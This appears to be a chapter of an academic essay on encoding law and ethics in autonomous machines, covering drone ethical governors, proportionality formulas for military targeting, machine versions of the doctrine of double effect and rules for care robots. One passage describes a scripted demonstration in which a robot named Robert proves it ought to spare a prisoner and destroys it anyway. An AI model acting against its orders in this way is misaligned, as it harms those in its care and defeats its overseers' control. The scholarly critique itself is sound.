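Checking whether a formula in the two lists is true takes almost no time, whereas searching for a proof in stit logic can take very long. The governor can also handle conflicting rules. Suppose an enemy convoy stops beside a museum, so that one rule requires an attack and another forbids it. Standard deontic logic cannot represent such a conflict consistently, but the governor checks the prohibitions first, finds that one applies and blocks the shot. Giving prohibitions priority is a sensible policy for killing, though the programmers built it into the order of the checks instead of writing it as a rule that a lawyer could read.

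The prototype loses the ability to reason about duties, so it cannot derive one obligation from another. It also has no contrary-to-duty obligations, which would specify what the drone ought to do after a strike that should not have happened, such as calling for medical help. Duties about anything other than firing don't fit into either list. The researchers wrote one of these, the treatment of people who surrender, directly into the algorithm. If an identified enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the drone treats them as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner.

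The obligations on the list are also weaker than ordinary obligations, because the governor only checks actions that the controller proposes. If the controller never proposes attacking a convoy, the drone does not attack it, even if it has an obligation to. An "obligation" in this system is therefore a second condition for permission. For an armed drone, this is probably safer than a governor that can start an attack on its own.

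Arkin's group later adapted the governor for a health-care robot that would sit with a person who has Parkinson's disease and their carer. The disease can stiffen the face, so carers may misread what the patient feels, and the robot was meant to step in when the relationship suffered. The military governor used obligations only as conditions on actions that another component had proposed, but the health-care robot's obligations also had to trigger actions, such as speaking up.

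### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan presented two simulated scenarios in which a drone follows a fixed route with orders to attack certain enemy forces inside two kill zones. To test the governor, the researchers had the controller propose an attack on every enemy target it identified.

In the first scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers are in a kill zone and the drone has identified them with enough certainty. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so both halves of the formula in the record above are true. The governor blocks the attack and reports which constraint was responsible.

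The governor blocked the shot, as one would hope, but only because of where the soldiers stood. The formula includes neither the funeral nor the mourners. If the family had held the ceremony in a field, this prohibition would not have applied, and any protection for the mourners would have had to come from another rule or from the estimate of civilian casualties. Someone also had to decide that a cemetery is a cultural landmark, although the rule's description mentions buildings and historic monuments but not graves.

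The second scenario brings in proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The program grades the expected collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property, as none, low, medium or high. The governor applies the rule with a table that sets the highest grade allowed for each level of military necessity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

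| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The researchers stated that these values and the figures they used to estimate damage were hypothetical. No army or court had approved them. Taken literally, the bottom row means that no amount of harm to civilians is excessive if the target is important enough, which conflicts with the purpose of the rule of proportionality. The table also does not specify how many deaths count as low, medium or high.

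The drone now finds an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, a crowded apartment building on another and a stationary taxi on a third. No prohibition applies to the convoy, and a rule requires the drone to engage enemy convoys. The program then compares different ways of carrying out the attack. It rejects those that would damage the hospital, because that is prohibited at any level of necessity, and those that would damage the apartment building, because the target is not important enough to justify that much harm. It finds a way to attack that spares both buildings, and the governor permits it.

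The attack it permits could kill the people in the taxi. The researchers said so plainly. They explained that the program had found no way of avoiding civilian casualties altogether, and that the importance of the target allowed for limited collateral damage. They had set the necessity at level 2, where the table accepts low damage. (They called this level relatively low when they described the mission and moderate when they described the convoy, but low damage is permissible at level 3 as well.)

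A reader may reasonably disagree with this result. If the passengers die, it is because of what someone wrote in one cell of a table and because the program classed their deaths as low. The governor's log would show every step, and a commander could change the cell. But the log would contain no justification for what the cell says, since no rule in the system leads to it.

Another weakness of the search is that it stops at the first acceptable option. The program starts with the most effective means of attack and chooses the least harmful way of using it. It moves on to less effective means only if the harm still exceeds what the table allows or if a prohibition rules it out. Once a more effective means is acceptable, the program would never consider a slightly less effective one that spares the taxi. This falls short of the principle the researchers wanted to follow, the philosopher Michael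 Walzer's stricter form of the doctrine of double effect, which demands real effort to reduce harm to civilians.

The two scenarios show little more than that the program applies its rules as its designers intended, because the simulator supplied the facts. The researchers called it a major assumption that machines will one day tell combatants from civilians accurately in the confusion of war. If the drone mistakes a wedding party for a convoy, all five checks can work correctly and still allow the attack.

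### Three legal tests as arithmetic

A five-row table is a crude version of a rule that military lawyers apply case by case. In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) proposed a finer approach to international humanitarian law, the modern name for the laws of war. They picked out the legal tests in the steps that NATO commanders go through before an attack and turned those tests into formulas. They regarded Arkin's work as more about morals than law, and they wanted to combine written rules with machine learning, which the governor did not do.

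The system has two parts. The first part lists the available attacks, then predicts and evaluates the results of each. It may use neural networks that nobody can fully explain. The second part applies the legal tests as explicit formulas, so that people can later see why an attack passed or failed.

The tests come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers stated them more clearly in an earlier paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022). Let A(x) be the military advantage a commander expects from attack x, and H(x) the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property.

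- **Precaution in choosing targets.** If A(x) ≈ A(y) and H(x) < H(y), choose x over y. When two targets offer a similar advantage, the commander must take the one that endangers civilians less.
- **Proportionality.** Attack x is lawful only if H(x) / A(x) ≤ p. The number p marks the point at which harm becomes excessive.
- **Minimisation.** Choose the attack y for which H(y) / A(y) is smaller than H(x) / A(x) for every other attack x.

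Both quantities are expected values. The system multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Suppose a night attack on a bridge has a 70% chance of hurting nobody and a 30% chance of a result that someone has scored as 10 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.

Now suppose a commander has four options and p is 0.5. All the numbers are invented.

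| Attack | Advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse by day | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Warehouse at night | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Bridge at night | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Radio mast at night | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

Attacking the warehouse by day fails the proportionality test, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. The other three options pass. The bridge offers the same advantage as the warehouse with less harm, so the precaution test rules out both attacks on the warehouse. The mast passes that test because no other target offers a similar advantage. The minimisation test leaves only the bridge, which has the lowest ratio.

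Attacking the mast would have done 2 units of harm and attacking the bridge 3, yet the test for minimising harm selects the bridge because it minimises the ratio rather than the harm itself. Kwik and colleagues had a legal reason for this, since the law requires only feasible precautions and commanders may reject one that would make them give up too much military advantage. But someone who reads "minimise civilian harm" in a description of the system would probably expect it to choose the mast, or at least to check whether the commander needs the bridge.

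In the 2023 version, the precaution test requires exactly equal advantage, whereas the treaty uses the word "similar". Advantages are measured as decimals, so two targets will almost never be exactly equal. The test is also redundant, because if two attacks have equal advantage and one does less harm, that one has the lower ratio of harm to advantage, and the minimisation test already rejects the other. The legal part of the system therefore amounts to finding the attack with the lowest ratio and checking it against p and any weapons treaties.

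The order of the tests causes a more serious problem. The commander also sets a minimum advantage, so that the system won't recommend pointless attacks, and the tests run in parallel on all the options. If an abandoned watchtower is added to the table, with an advantage of 1 and a harm of 0.1, its ratio is 0.1, and it passes the minimisation test in place of the bridge. If the commander requires an advantage of at least 3, the watchtower is ruled out too, and no options remain. Zurek and colleagues wrote that an empty list means no attack can meet the military goals and comply with the law, but in this example the bridge does both. The mistake leads to restraint, which is better here than the opposite, and engineers could correct it by removing the pointless options first. It still shows that formulas that look reasonable individually can differ from the law when combined.

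The proportionality test printed in the 2023 paper also contains what must be a slip. It replaces harm with a civilian value, C, which rises as harm falls, and an attack passes if A(x) ≤ p × C(x). A greater military advantage therefore makes the test harder to pass, which is the opposite of the legal rule and of the paper's own description. An attack that achieves almost nothing could pass despite heavy harm to civilians. If C is 1 / H, the condition should be A(x) × C(x) ≥ 1 / p. Readers can find the slip because the rule is explicit, which supports the case for explicit rules. But checking that a program follows the printed formula would not reveal the mistake.

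### Where the numbers come from

The calculation is easy once someone has supplied A, H and p. Zurek and colleagues agreed that the main difficulty is evaluating the possible results, which they called "the key technical and moral challenge". They suggested that experts can write a formula that calculates harm and advantage from facts such as the number of civilians nearby, or that people can score many imagined results to train a program that predicts the scores of new ones. Military advantage can combine narrower values, such as the ground gained and the disruption of enemy activity.

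They offered no value for p and no procedure for setting it. It cannot be a constant of the law, because it depends on the scoring scale. If scorers rate advantage out of 100 instead of 10, every ratio becomes ten times smaller, and p has to shrink by the same factor. Dividing one score by another also assumes that a score of 8 means twice as much as a score of 4. People who rate the loss of a clinic as 8 and the loss of a barn as 4 may only mean that losing the clinic is worse.

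Whether an attack is lawful can also depend on a probability threshold. The system considers only results whose probability exceeds this threshold, so that it includes those with a reasonable chance of happening. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the attack on the bridge hits a crowded shelter, with a harm of 300. This adds 3 units to the expected harm, doubling it to 6, and raises the ratio to 0.6, which makes the attack unlawful. If the threshold is 2%, the system leaves the shelter out and the attack is lawful.

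Many lawyers would say it is a mistake to look for the right numbers at all, because proportionality calls for judgement. Zurek and colleagues pointed out that every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but it is unclear whether a health worker's death is graver than a farmer's, or whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. If the enemy's high command were meeting in one of these buildings, reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to attack.

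Schieman (2024), of the US Military Academy at West Point, made a broader objection in *LAWS and the Law*. Schieman argued that following an abstract rule is much harder than it looks, because rules are of many kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying them takes what Schieman called global reasoning. The cemetery illustrates the last two difficulties. Whether it is "cultural property" depends on what the term means in that treaty, and whether to attack there may depend on who is being buried and how the attack would affect the rest of the war.

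Zurek and colleagues replied that the legal test is what value a reasonable attacker would have placed on the advantage and the harm in the same circumstances, not whether the balance was uniquely correct. A commander who attacked the hotel would have to state the expected advantage and the estimated harm and argue that the attack seemed proportionate. The commander would not have to explain how much weight each additional officer or waiter received, and probably could not. Zurek and colleagues argued that if a person's unexplained judgement is legally acceptable, the part of the system that evaluates results need not be fully explainable either.

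I find this reply convincing against the demand for one right number, but much less so as a defence of the system. If reasonable commanders differ, there is a range of acceptable answers, but a machine can still fall outside it. Suppose half of the people who score an attack consider the harm slight and rate it 2, while the other half know that the building is the only clinic in the district and rate it 8. A program that learns from all of them may predict 5, which nobody thought was right. The legal standard also refers to the circumstances of the attack, while the scorers work months earlier from descriptions. And a commander who notices that a case is unlike the others can change their mind, whereas p stays fixed until someone resets it.

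The model works best where few of its tests are needed. Kwik and colleagues pointed out that the tests of proportionality and minimisation can be skipped where there are no civilians to harm, and that a weapon that is bad at telling military from civilian objects may still be lawful if it operates only under water. In such places H is close to zero and p hardly matters. A commander can also do the evaluation and leave only the arithmetic to the machine. Zurek and colleagues held that the commander remains legally responsible for the attack either way.

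Neither paper ran the system through a scenario. Kwik and colleagues outlined a way to verify it, in which engineers would measure the accuracy of the sensors and predictions statistically, and lawyers and logicians would examine the tests. The mistake in the printed formula suggests that the review by lawyers and logicians is needed.

### Better than a soldier?

Arkin argued in several works around that time that a governed robot could obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, without claiming it would be perfect. A robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself. It feels no fear or anger, it might one day have better sensors than people, and its recordings could expose war crimes by the soldiers around it. The governor's designers also expected it to evaluate more options than a typical soldier would when force is called for.

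I think the argument about self-protection is the strongest. Waiting to be certain may get a soldier killed, but a drone may only be shot down, so its makers can use a governor that blocks an attack whenever there is doubt. This argument is weaker when the drone is protecting troops on the ground, because they then bear the risk of its caution.

Still, the 2009 demonstration did not test the comparison, because no soldiers or pilots faced the same two scenarios. The simulated drone also did not have to distinguish a hospital from a convoy on its own. A fair test would count unlawful attacks by people and by machines in similar conditions, including smoke, decoys and enemies who have learned how the governor works. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller (2022) compared machines and soldiers as a legal question. They used the name "techno-pessimists" for scholars who insist that autonomous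 weapons cannot comply with the laws of war and never will. The claim that they never will is difficult to defend, given how quickly machine perception has improved, but those who reject the pessimists' view still need evidence about particular weapons in particular places.

Other critics would still object even if the machines did better than soldiers. Zurek and colleagues listed three of their worries: it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for what the machine does, it is dehumanising to let machines decide about killing, and states may go to war more readily. For example, if drones committed half as many unlawful attacks per mission as soldiers do, but governments ordered three times as many missions because no soldiers were at risk, the total number of unlawful attacks would rise by half, and no check on individual shots could prevent that increase.

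### Military policy in late 2026

The *ASIMOV* programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. The governor and the three legal tests don't measure ethical difficulty. They treat a convoy in the desert and a convoy beside a hospital simply as inputs, though one would want much more evidence before trusting a machine with the second.

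DARPA (2024) announced in December that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. Keller reported in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the programme has two phases and lasts 24 months, and compared the planned benchmarks to the readiness levels engineers have used since the 1970s to rate new technology. A contractor that began at the time of the announcement would finish in December 2026. There seem to be no public results yet, so it is too early to tell whether the seven teams can agree on what makes a situation ethically difficult.

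States have failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons and refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

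The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide only afterwards whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The new task goes a little further than the group's previous mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the decision a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations.

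The existing treaties therefore remain the specification for at least two more years for anyone who wants to write the law as formulas. Kwik and colleagues had argued for building on general law in any case, because some states would stay outside a new convention. The Red Cross also wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and none of the three tests could express such a rule. The result of H / A ≤ p is the same whether a commander or a neural network supplied the numbers. A formula for human control would have to refer to who decides and when, which requires an operator for agency like the one in stit logic. States would also have to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Zurek and colleagues noted that some people take it to mean that a person is involved in every attack, while others think it is enough for people to make the important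 decisions before they switch the weapon on.

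## The doctrine of double effect written as a computable test

The hospital codes and the drone's rules apply to what a machine does, whatever its reasons. The drone's designers wanted to follow a stricter form of the doctrine of double effect, which also considers what the agent intends. Under the doctrine, an action with both good and bad effects can be permissible if the agent foresees the harm without intending it, the harm is not the means to the good effect, and the good sufficiently outweighs the harm. For example, a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to stop the pain, knowing that it could shorten the patient's life, but may not give a lethal dose to end the pain by killing the patient, because death would then be the means of relief.

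Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned the doctrine into a test that a theorem prover can run. They chose it partly because it is central to many legal systems, and partly because experiments had found that people's answers to moral dilemmas tend to fit it, whatever their ethical views. But the paper also cites an experiment in which people judged a robot in such a dilemma differently from a human, which makes the second reason weaker for robots than for people.

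### Why the logic needs intentions

Suppose two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The actions and consequences are the same, but only the car without that intention complies with the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used this example to show that checking compliance requires knowing what a system intends as well as what it does.

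Treating "intends" or "knows" as an ordinary predicate can lead to contradictions. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe is the owner, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. Ordinary logic lets us swap two names for the same thing, so it follows that the detective does know that Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction. Modal operators for knowledge, belief and intention can block the swap. *Strength Factors* (2017), a paper by the same group, notes that the doctrine also needs a theory of physical events, because applying it requires working out what an action will cause.

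### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic that has both parts. The part about events describes the world with fluents, which are conditions whose truth can change over time, such as dead(P) for "P is dead". The formula holds(f, t) means that fluent f is true at time t, and happens(e, t) means that event e occurs at time t. Events initiate some fluents and terminate others, and a fluent stays as it was until an event changes it.

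The other part consists of modal operators. The main ones are:

- K(a, t, φ): agent a knows at time t that φ.
- B(a, t, φ): a believes that φ.
- D(a, t, φ): a desires that φ.
- I(a, t, φ): a intends that φ.
- O(a, t, σ, φ): in situation σ, a ought to bring about φ.

The calculus also has operators for perception, communication and common knowledge. Operators can be nested, so the calculus can express that a robot believes that a nurse intends to leave. Inference rules, rather than possible worlds, define what each operator means.

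Under one of these rules, an agent intends φ if it believes that it is in situation σ, believes that it ought to bring about φ in σ, and really has that obligation. Under another, an agent that intends an action perceives itself performing it, and whatever an agent perceives in this calculus is true. Together the rules imply that an agent who correctly recognises a duty to act does act. Compliance is therefore part of the logic, whereas the two hospital robots needed a separate assumption that they comply with their duties. A robot that correctly recognises a duty to act but fails to do so because its arm jams would contradict the rules.

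### The clauses in symbols

The test applies to an action α by agent a at time t in situation σ. Γ is the set of background formulas, including the facts of the case. "Γ ⊢ φ" means φ is provable from Γ, and "Γ ⊬ φ" means it is not. A function μ gives each fluent a utility at each moment, positive for good effects and negative for bad ones. H is the test's time horizon, and γ is the margin by which good must exceed harm. Below, g is any good effect and b is any bad one.

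| Clause | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) | There is no proof that the action is forbidden. |
| F2 | Γ ⊢ Σ (μ of what α initiates − μ of what α terminates) > γ, summed over the moments from t+1 to H | The good outweighs the harm by more than γ. |
| F3a | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for some g | The agent intends at least one good effect. |
| F3b | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every b | There is no proof that the agent intends a bad effect. |
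| F4 | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)) for every b and g | No bad effect is a means to a good one. |

Ending something bad counts as a good effect, and ending something good counts as a bad one. The good effect in F3a must also be large enough to satisfy F2 on its own, so intending a trivial good effect is not enough.

The paper introduces the symbol ▷, read "is a means to". To test whether b is a means to g, the program deletes every formula that mentions a person or thing involved in b. If g no longer occurs, b was a means to it. For example, if a thrown stone breaks a window, deleting the formulas that mention the stone leaves the window whole, so the throw was a means to breaking it.

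Two formulas in the paper are misprinted. F1 has an extra negation sign, so an action would pass only if nobody could prove it permitted. The definition of ▷ keeps the formulas it should delete. The paper's prose explanations make the intended meaning clear.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state a fifth clause in words but do not formalize it. It requires that the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to cause the harm. They left formalizing it for later because that involves reasoning about what the agent would prefer in different circumstances, which is hard to compute.

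F1 and F3b require only that there be no proof of something bad, whereas Bringsjord and colleagues had required a proof that the action is permissible. If the ethical code did not mention hospital robot R1, the robot would pass F1 whatever it did. Armed and medical robots should probably have the stricter default of requiring proof that an action is permissible.

### Two trolleys

A runaway trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, who cannot get off the track in time. In the first scenario, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person, P3. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 in front of the trolley, which stops the trolley and kills P3. Most people who know these cases accept the switch and reject the push, which is consistent with the doctrine.

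In the simulations, a death has utility −1, everything else has utility 0, and γ is 0.5. The trolley moves one position per moment. P1 stands at position 4 of the main track and P2 at position 5. The switch moves the trolley from position 3 of the main track to the start of the side track. P3 stands at position 3 of the side track. In the other scenario, the agent pushes P3 onto position 3 of the main track.

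Both actions satisfy the first four entries in the table:

- **F1.** Nothing in the background formulas forbids either action.
- **F2.** Either action saves two people and kills one. Compared with doing nothing, the balance is +1 at each moment, which is more than 0.5.
- **F3a.** The background formulas include an obligation to save P1 and P2. The agent knows the situation and believes it has this obligation, so by the rule above it intends to save them.
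- **F3b.** There is no proof that the agent intends P3's death.

F4 distinguishes the two scenarios. If we delete every formula that mentions P3 from the first, the trolley still turns onto the side track, which is now empty, and P1 and P2 survive. P3's death was therefore a side effect. If we do the same in the second, there is nobody to push, so the trolley reaches positions 4 and 5 and kills both people. P3's death was therefore a means, and the push fails the test.

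The researchers' program, ShadowProver, alternates between running an ordinary first-order prover and applying the rules for the modal operators. Before each call to the ordinary prover, it replaces every formula that begins with a modal operator with a plain symbol, so that the prover cannot swap names inside the formula. Simulating the events took 0.59 to 1.12 seconds per run, with 39 background formulas for the switch and 38 for the push. Checking F1, F3a and F3b took 0.57 seconds for the two scenarios combined. Checking F4 took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push.

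These times are encouraging for a case with three people and one decision, but they give no upper limit for larger cases. The calculus contains first-order logic, and no program can determine for every first-order formula whether it follows from given premises. If a search for a forbidden intention runs out of time, F3b has not been established, but the robot may have to act anyway. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord were "cautiously optimistic" because people who verify software face the same problem and often succeed. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019), Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler later argued that logics for ethics place different demands on a prover than other logics, such as logics of time, and sketched an algorithm to help with some of them.

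### Utilities, intentions and descriptions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not explain where the utilities should come from. They suggested that a machine might learn them, acknowledged good arguments that this is very hard, and assumed that the utility function already exists. F2 adds up utilities over time, so a benefit worth 0.01 at each moment comes to 0.1 over ten moments and fails against a γ of 0.5, but comes to 1 over a hundred moments and passes. The paper describes a longer horizon as making the doctrine stronger. This is true of the clauses on intention and means, which then cover more effects, but with constant utilities F2 becomes easier to satisfy.

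The trolley agent intends to save P1 and P2 because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote an obligation to do so into the premises. They defended this by comparing it to experiments in which people are told to save the two. Read literally, the formula obliges the agent to ensure that P1 and P2 never die, which no rescuer can guarantee. Some people object that one could derive intentions from utilities instead. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord replied that winning a million dollars has high utility, but most people do not intend to win it, because they know they probably can't.

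For a robot that runs on some other kind of software, they proposed a "gray box" requirement, under which the checker must at least be able to find out what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do. A classical planning program easily meets the requirement about intentions because people give it an explicit goal. A system that only maximises a reward would need explicit goals added. A complete black box cannot be verified, and asking it what it intends means trusting its answer.

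Inferring intentions from goals makes F3b very easy to satisfy. An agent that pushes P3 has the goal of saving P1 and P2, so by this test it does not intend P3's death, and only F4 forbids the push. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also discussed the philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which allows harm as a means as long as the agent doesn't explicitly intend it. Dropping F4 gives this more permissive doctrine, which permits both the push and the switch.

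F4 in turn depends on how the programmer describes the effects. Suppose the programmer records the harm in the second scenario as "there is a casualty", without naming P3. The program then does not delete the formulas about P3. Under the formulas that remain, the push still stops the trolley, so the program counts the casualty as a side effect and allows the push, even though the utilities, the people and the tracks have not changed.

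The test can also forbid acts that should be allowed. A vaccination gives a child a sore arm and, later, immunity. Deleting every formula that mentions the child also deletes the immunity, so the sore arm counts as a means and a robot nurse may not vaccinate. The researchers noticed that the definition becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same objects, and called it "far from perfect" but good enough for a first attempt. They also dealt with one kind of redescription, where the same person has two names, by deleting formulas that contain any name provably equal to the original. This does not help when the description of the harm doesn't mention the person.

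### A robot that acts against its own judgement

Akrasia is the philosophical term for acting against one's own better judgement, as when a person knows they should stop drinking but orders another. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014) argued that a robot could show a purely intellectual version of this. They were thinking of military robots that might take revenge on prisoners.

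Their definition has eight conditions, which Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) reproduced in the lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*. In short, the robot believes that it ought to do one thing, desires to do another, and knows that it cannot do both. The desire overrides the belief, the robot acts on the desire, and afterwards it believes that it ought to have acted otherwise. To establish that the desire caused the action, one shows that the action can be proved from the premises when they include the desire but not when they leave it out.

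The demonstration used a small humanoid robot called Robert, which had orders to detain enemy robots without harming them. In the scenario, enemy robots had previously knocked Robert over. In the first run, Robert proved that it ought not to destroy its prisoner, then destroyed the prisoner anyway. In the second run, an ethical control system connected to Robert's operating system stopped it from doing so.

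The researchers wrote the desire for revenge into the scenario, so the demonstration is not evidence that robots will develop such a desire. Their explanation of how the fault could arise is more useful. Robert's makers installed a self-defence module and later added one for handling prisoners. Each module passed its own checks, but nobody checked the two together. The formal definition of akrasia, however, is hard to reconcile with the calculus. If Robert correctly believes that it ought to spare the prisoner, the rule about duties implies that it intends to, but the definition requires that it doesn't. Robert can therefore be akratic only if it is wrong about its duty or its situation, or if its premises are inconsistent.

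The proposed remedy was to place ethical checks between the robot's hardware and all its higher-level software, and to check every new module before installation. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, argued that restricting only the obviously dangerous abilities leaves unforeseen misconduct possible, and that only checks in the operating system can guarantee that the chosen ethical theory stays in force. Such checks would make the code harder to bypass, but they would not correct a bad definition of "means".

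### A gun that refuses to fire

In the same year, the three researchers proposed applying this work to weapons that people carry. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that has information that there is a rifle in a man's car. The system locks the rifle when he tries to use it in a supermarket car park, and alerts the police. If he then attacks people with a knife, the system leaves the officers' guns unlocked.

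The researchers simulated two decisions as proofs. In the first, ShadowProver took less than a second on a laptop to prove that the gun must lock. In the second, it took three seconds to prove that a gun must not lock, because killing the attacker to save four officers satisfied the doctrine of double effect. Everything else, including the guns, the sensors and the ability to recognise an attacker, was only proposed. The system would have to determine what the person holding the weapon intends, which the simulations supplied as a premise. Sensors will also disagree in practice. Bringsjord and colleagues addressed this problem in their work on adjudicating arguments, in which one artificial agent has to decide between contradictory reports from others.

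The main ethical premise was that it is forbidden to prevent other people from achieving their goals, unless the doctrine of double effect makes an exception. The paper bases this on the fact that killing someone ends any chance they had of reaching their goals. As worded, the premise also forbids outbidding someone at an auction. The paper's definition of "prevent" is too narrow, because it requires the person doing the preventing to know the victim's goal and how the victim means to achieve it. The rule therefore does not apply to a gunman who fires at strangers without knowing either.

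The paper does not explain why, in the second decision, the attacker's death is not the means of saving the officers. Under the 2017 definition, it is not the means because if you delete the attacker, the danger disappears and the officers survive anyway. This gives the result the researchers wanted, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who is part of a danger, guilty or not. If a patient has a deadly infection, deleting the patient leaves the rest of the ward healthy. Killing the patient to protect the others would therefore pass F4, and the hospital would have to rely on F1, an explicit rule against killing patients, to forbid it.

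The researchers replied to the objection that criminals will get guns without the system by saying that AI elsewhere in a city full of sensors could notice the weapons on the way. This would extend the system from locking a gun to surveilling everyone who might be carrying one, a drawback the researchers did not weigh. They also replied to the objection that hackers will remove the system, saying that engineers could build the checks into hardware, though they conceded that this needed a longer discussion.

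### Kant's test of an action and its purpose

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) offers a way to judge purposes without assigning utilities. Immanuel Kant held that you should act only on a principle that you could will everyone to follow. Olson writes such a principle as For(action, purpose) and tests it by supposing that everyone with that purpose acts in that way. If the action would then no longer achieve the purpose, a contradiction follows and the principle is impermissible. For example, Karli wants to promise falsely to repay a loan so that she can travel. If everyone who wanted travel money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and hers would not get her the money. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save their life passes, because the operation would still work if every surgeon did the same. Olson sets out three proofs by hand, and each depends on facts supplied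 beforehand, such as that people stop believing promises once others break them. Without that fact, Karli's plan would pass. Olson acknowledges that redescription is a problem here too, since a murderer's act may become permissible if someone describes it as destroying a collection of cells. The logic also has trouble capturing the right reasons for acting, as it was meant to do. From the proof that Karli may not refuse all help to others for the sake of leisure, Olson derives an obligation to help someone, but the formula still contains the original purpose, so read literally it requires Karli to help other people in order to have more leisure time.

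## An assistive robot in the home and its rules with exceptions

The test for double effect needs a logic of beliefs and intentions that few nurses or lawyers could read. The main current line of work on care robots uses plainer rules that people without technical training can help write. Researchers call them SLEEC rules because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Each rule has the form "when something happens, then do this, unless an exception applies". The "unless" clause, called a defeater, cancels or replaces what the rule would otherwise require.

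### The curtain rule

The standard example, from a 2022 paper by Beverley Townsend and colleagues, is a robot in a nursing home whose user tells it to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the user is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why. If the undressed user is also highly distressed, the robot should open them.

The table's fourth column gives the rule's verdict for every combination of conditions. The last two give the verdicts if someone drops the "in which case" clauses and replaces each "unless" with "or".

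| Asked? | Dressed? | Highly distressed? | Verdict | Inclusive "or" | Exclusive "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Open | Open | Open |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | No duty | Keep closed |
| Yes | No | No | Keep closed and explain | No duty | Keep closed |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open | No duty | Open |
| No | Either | Either | No duty | No duty | No duty |

An inclusive "or" is true when at least one of its parts is true. On this reading, a request requires only that the robot opens the curtains, or the user is undressed, or the user is highly distressed. If the user is undressed, the requirement is already met, so the robot may open the curtains without breaking the rule. An exclusive "or" is true when exactly one of its two parts is true. This reading gives the right result when the user is undressed, but if the user is dressed and highly distressed, the robot has to keep the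 curtains closed for no reason.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, defined "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". The sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that Ana stays away if she is in Rome, but a speaker can add without contradiction that she may then join remotely. Reading "unless" as an exclusive "or" therefore adds something that the sentence does not mean. Their definition is equivalent to the inclusive "or", so the "in which case" clauses have to specify what happens when an exception applies.

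Let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. Let o be the obligation to open the curtains, n the obligation not to open them, and s the obligation to explain. The rule then becomes three conditionals:

- a ∧ d → o
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

### From principles to rules

Townsend's method starts with broad principles, such as privacy, and a list of what the robot can sense and do. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and other experts draft a rule and look for situations where it conflicts with another rule or with the robot's abilities. They refine the rule, often by adding an exception, and repeat the process until they find no new conflicts.

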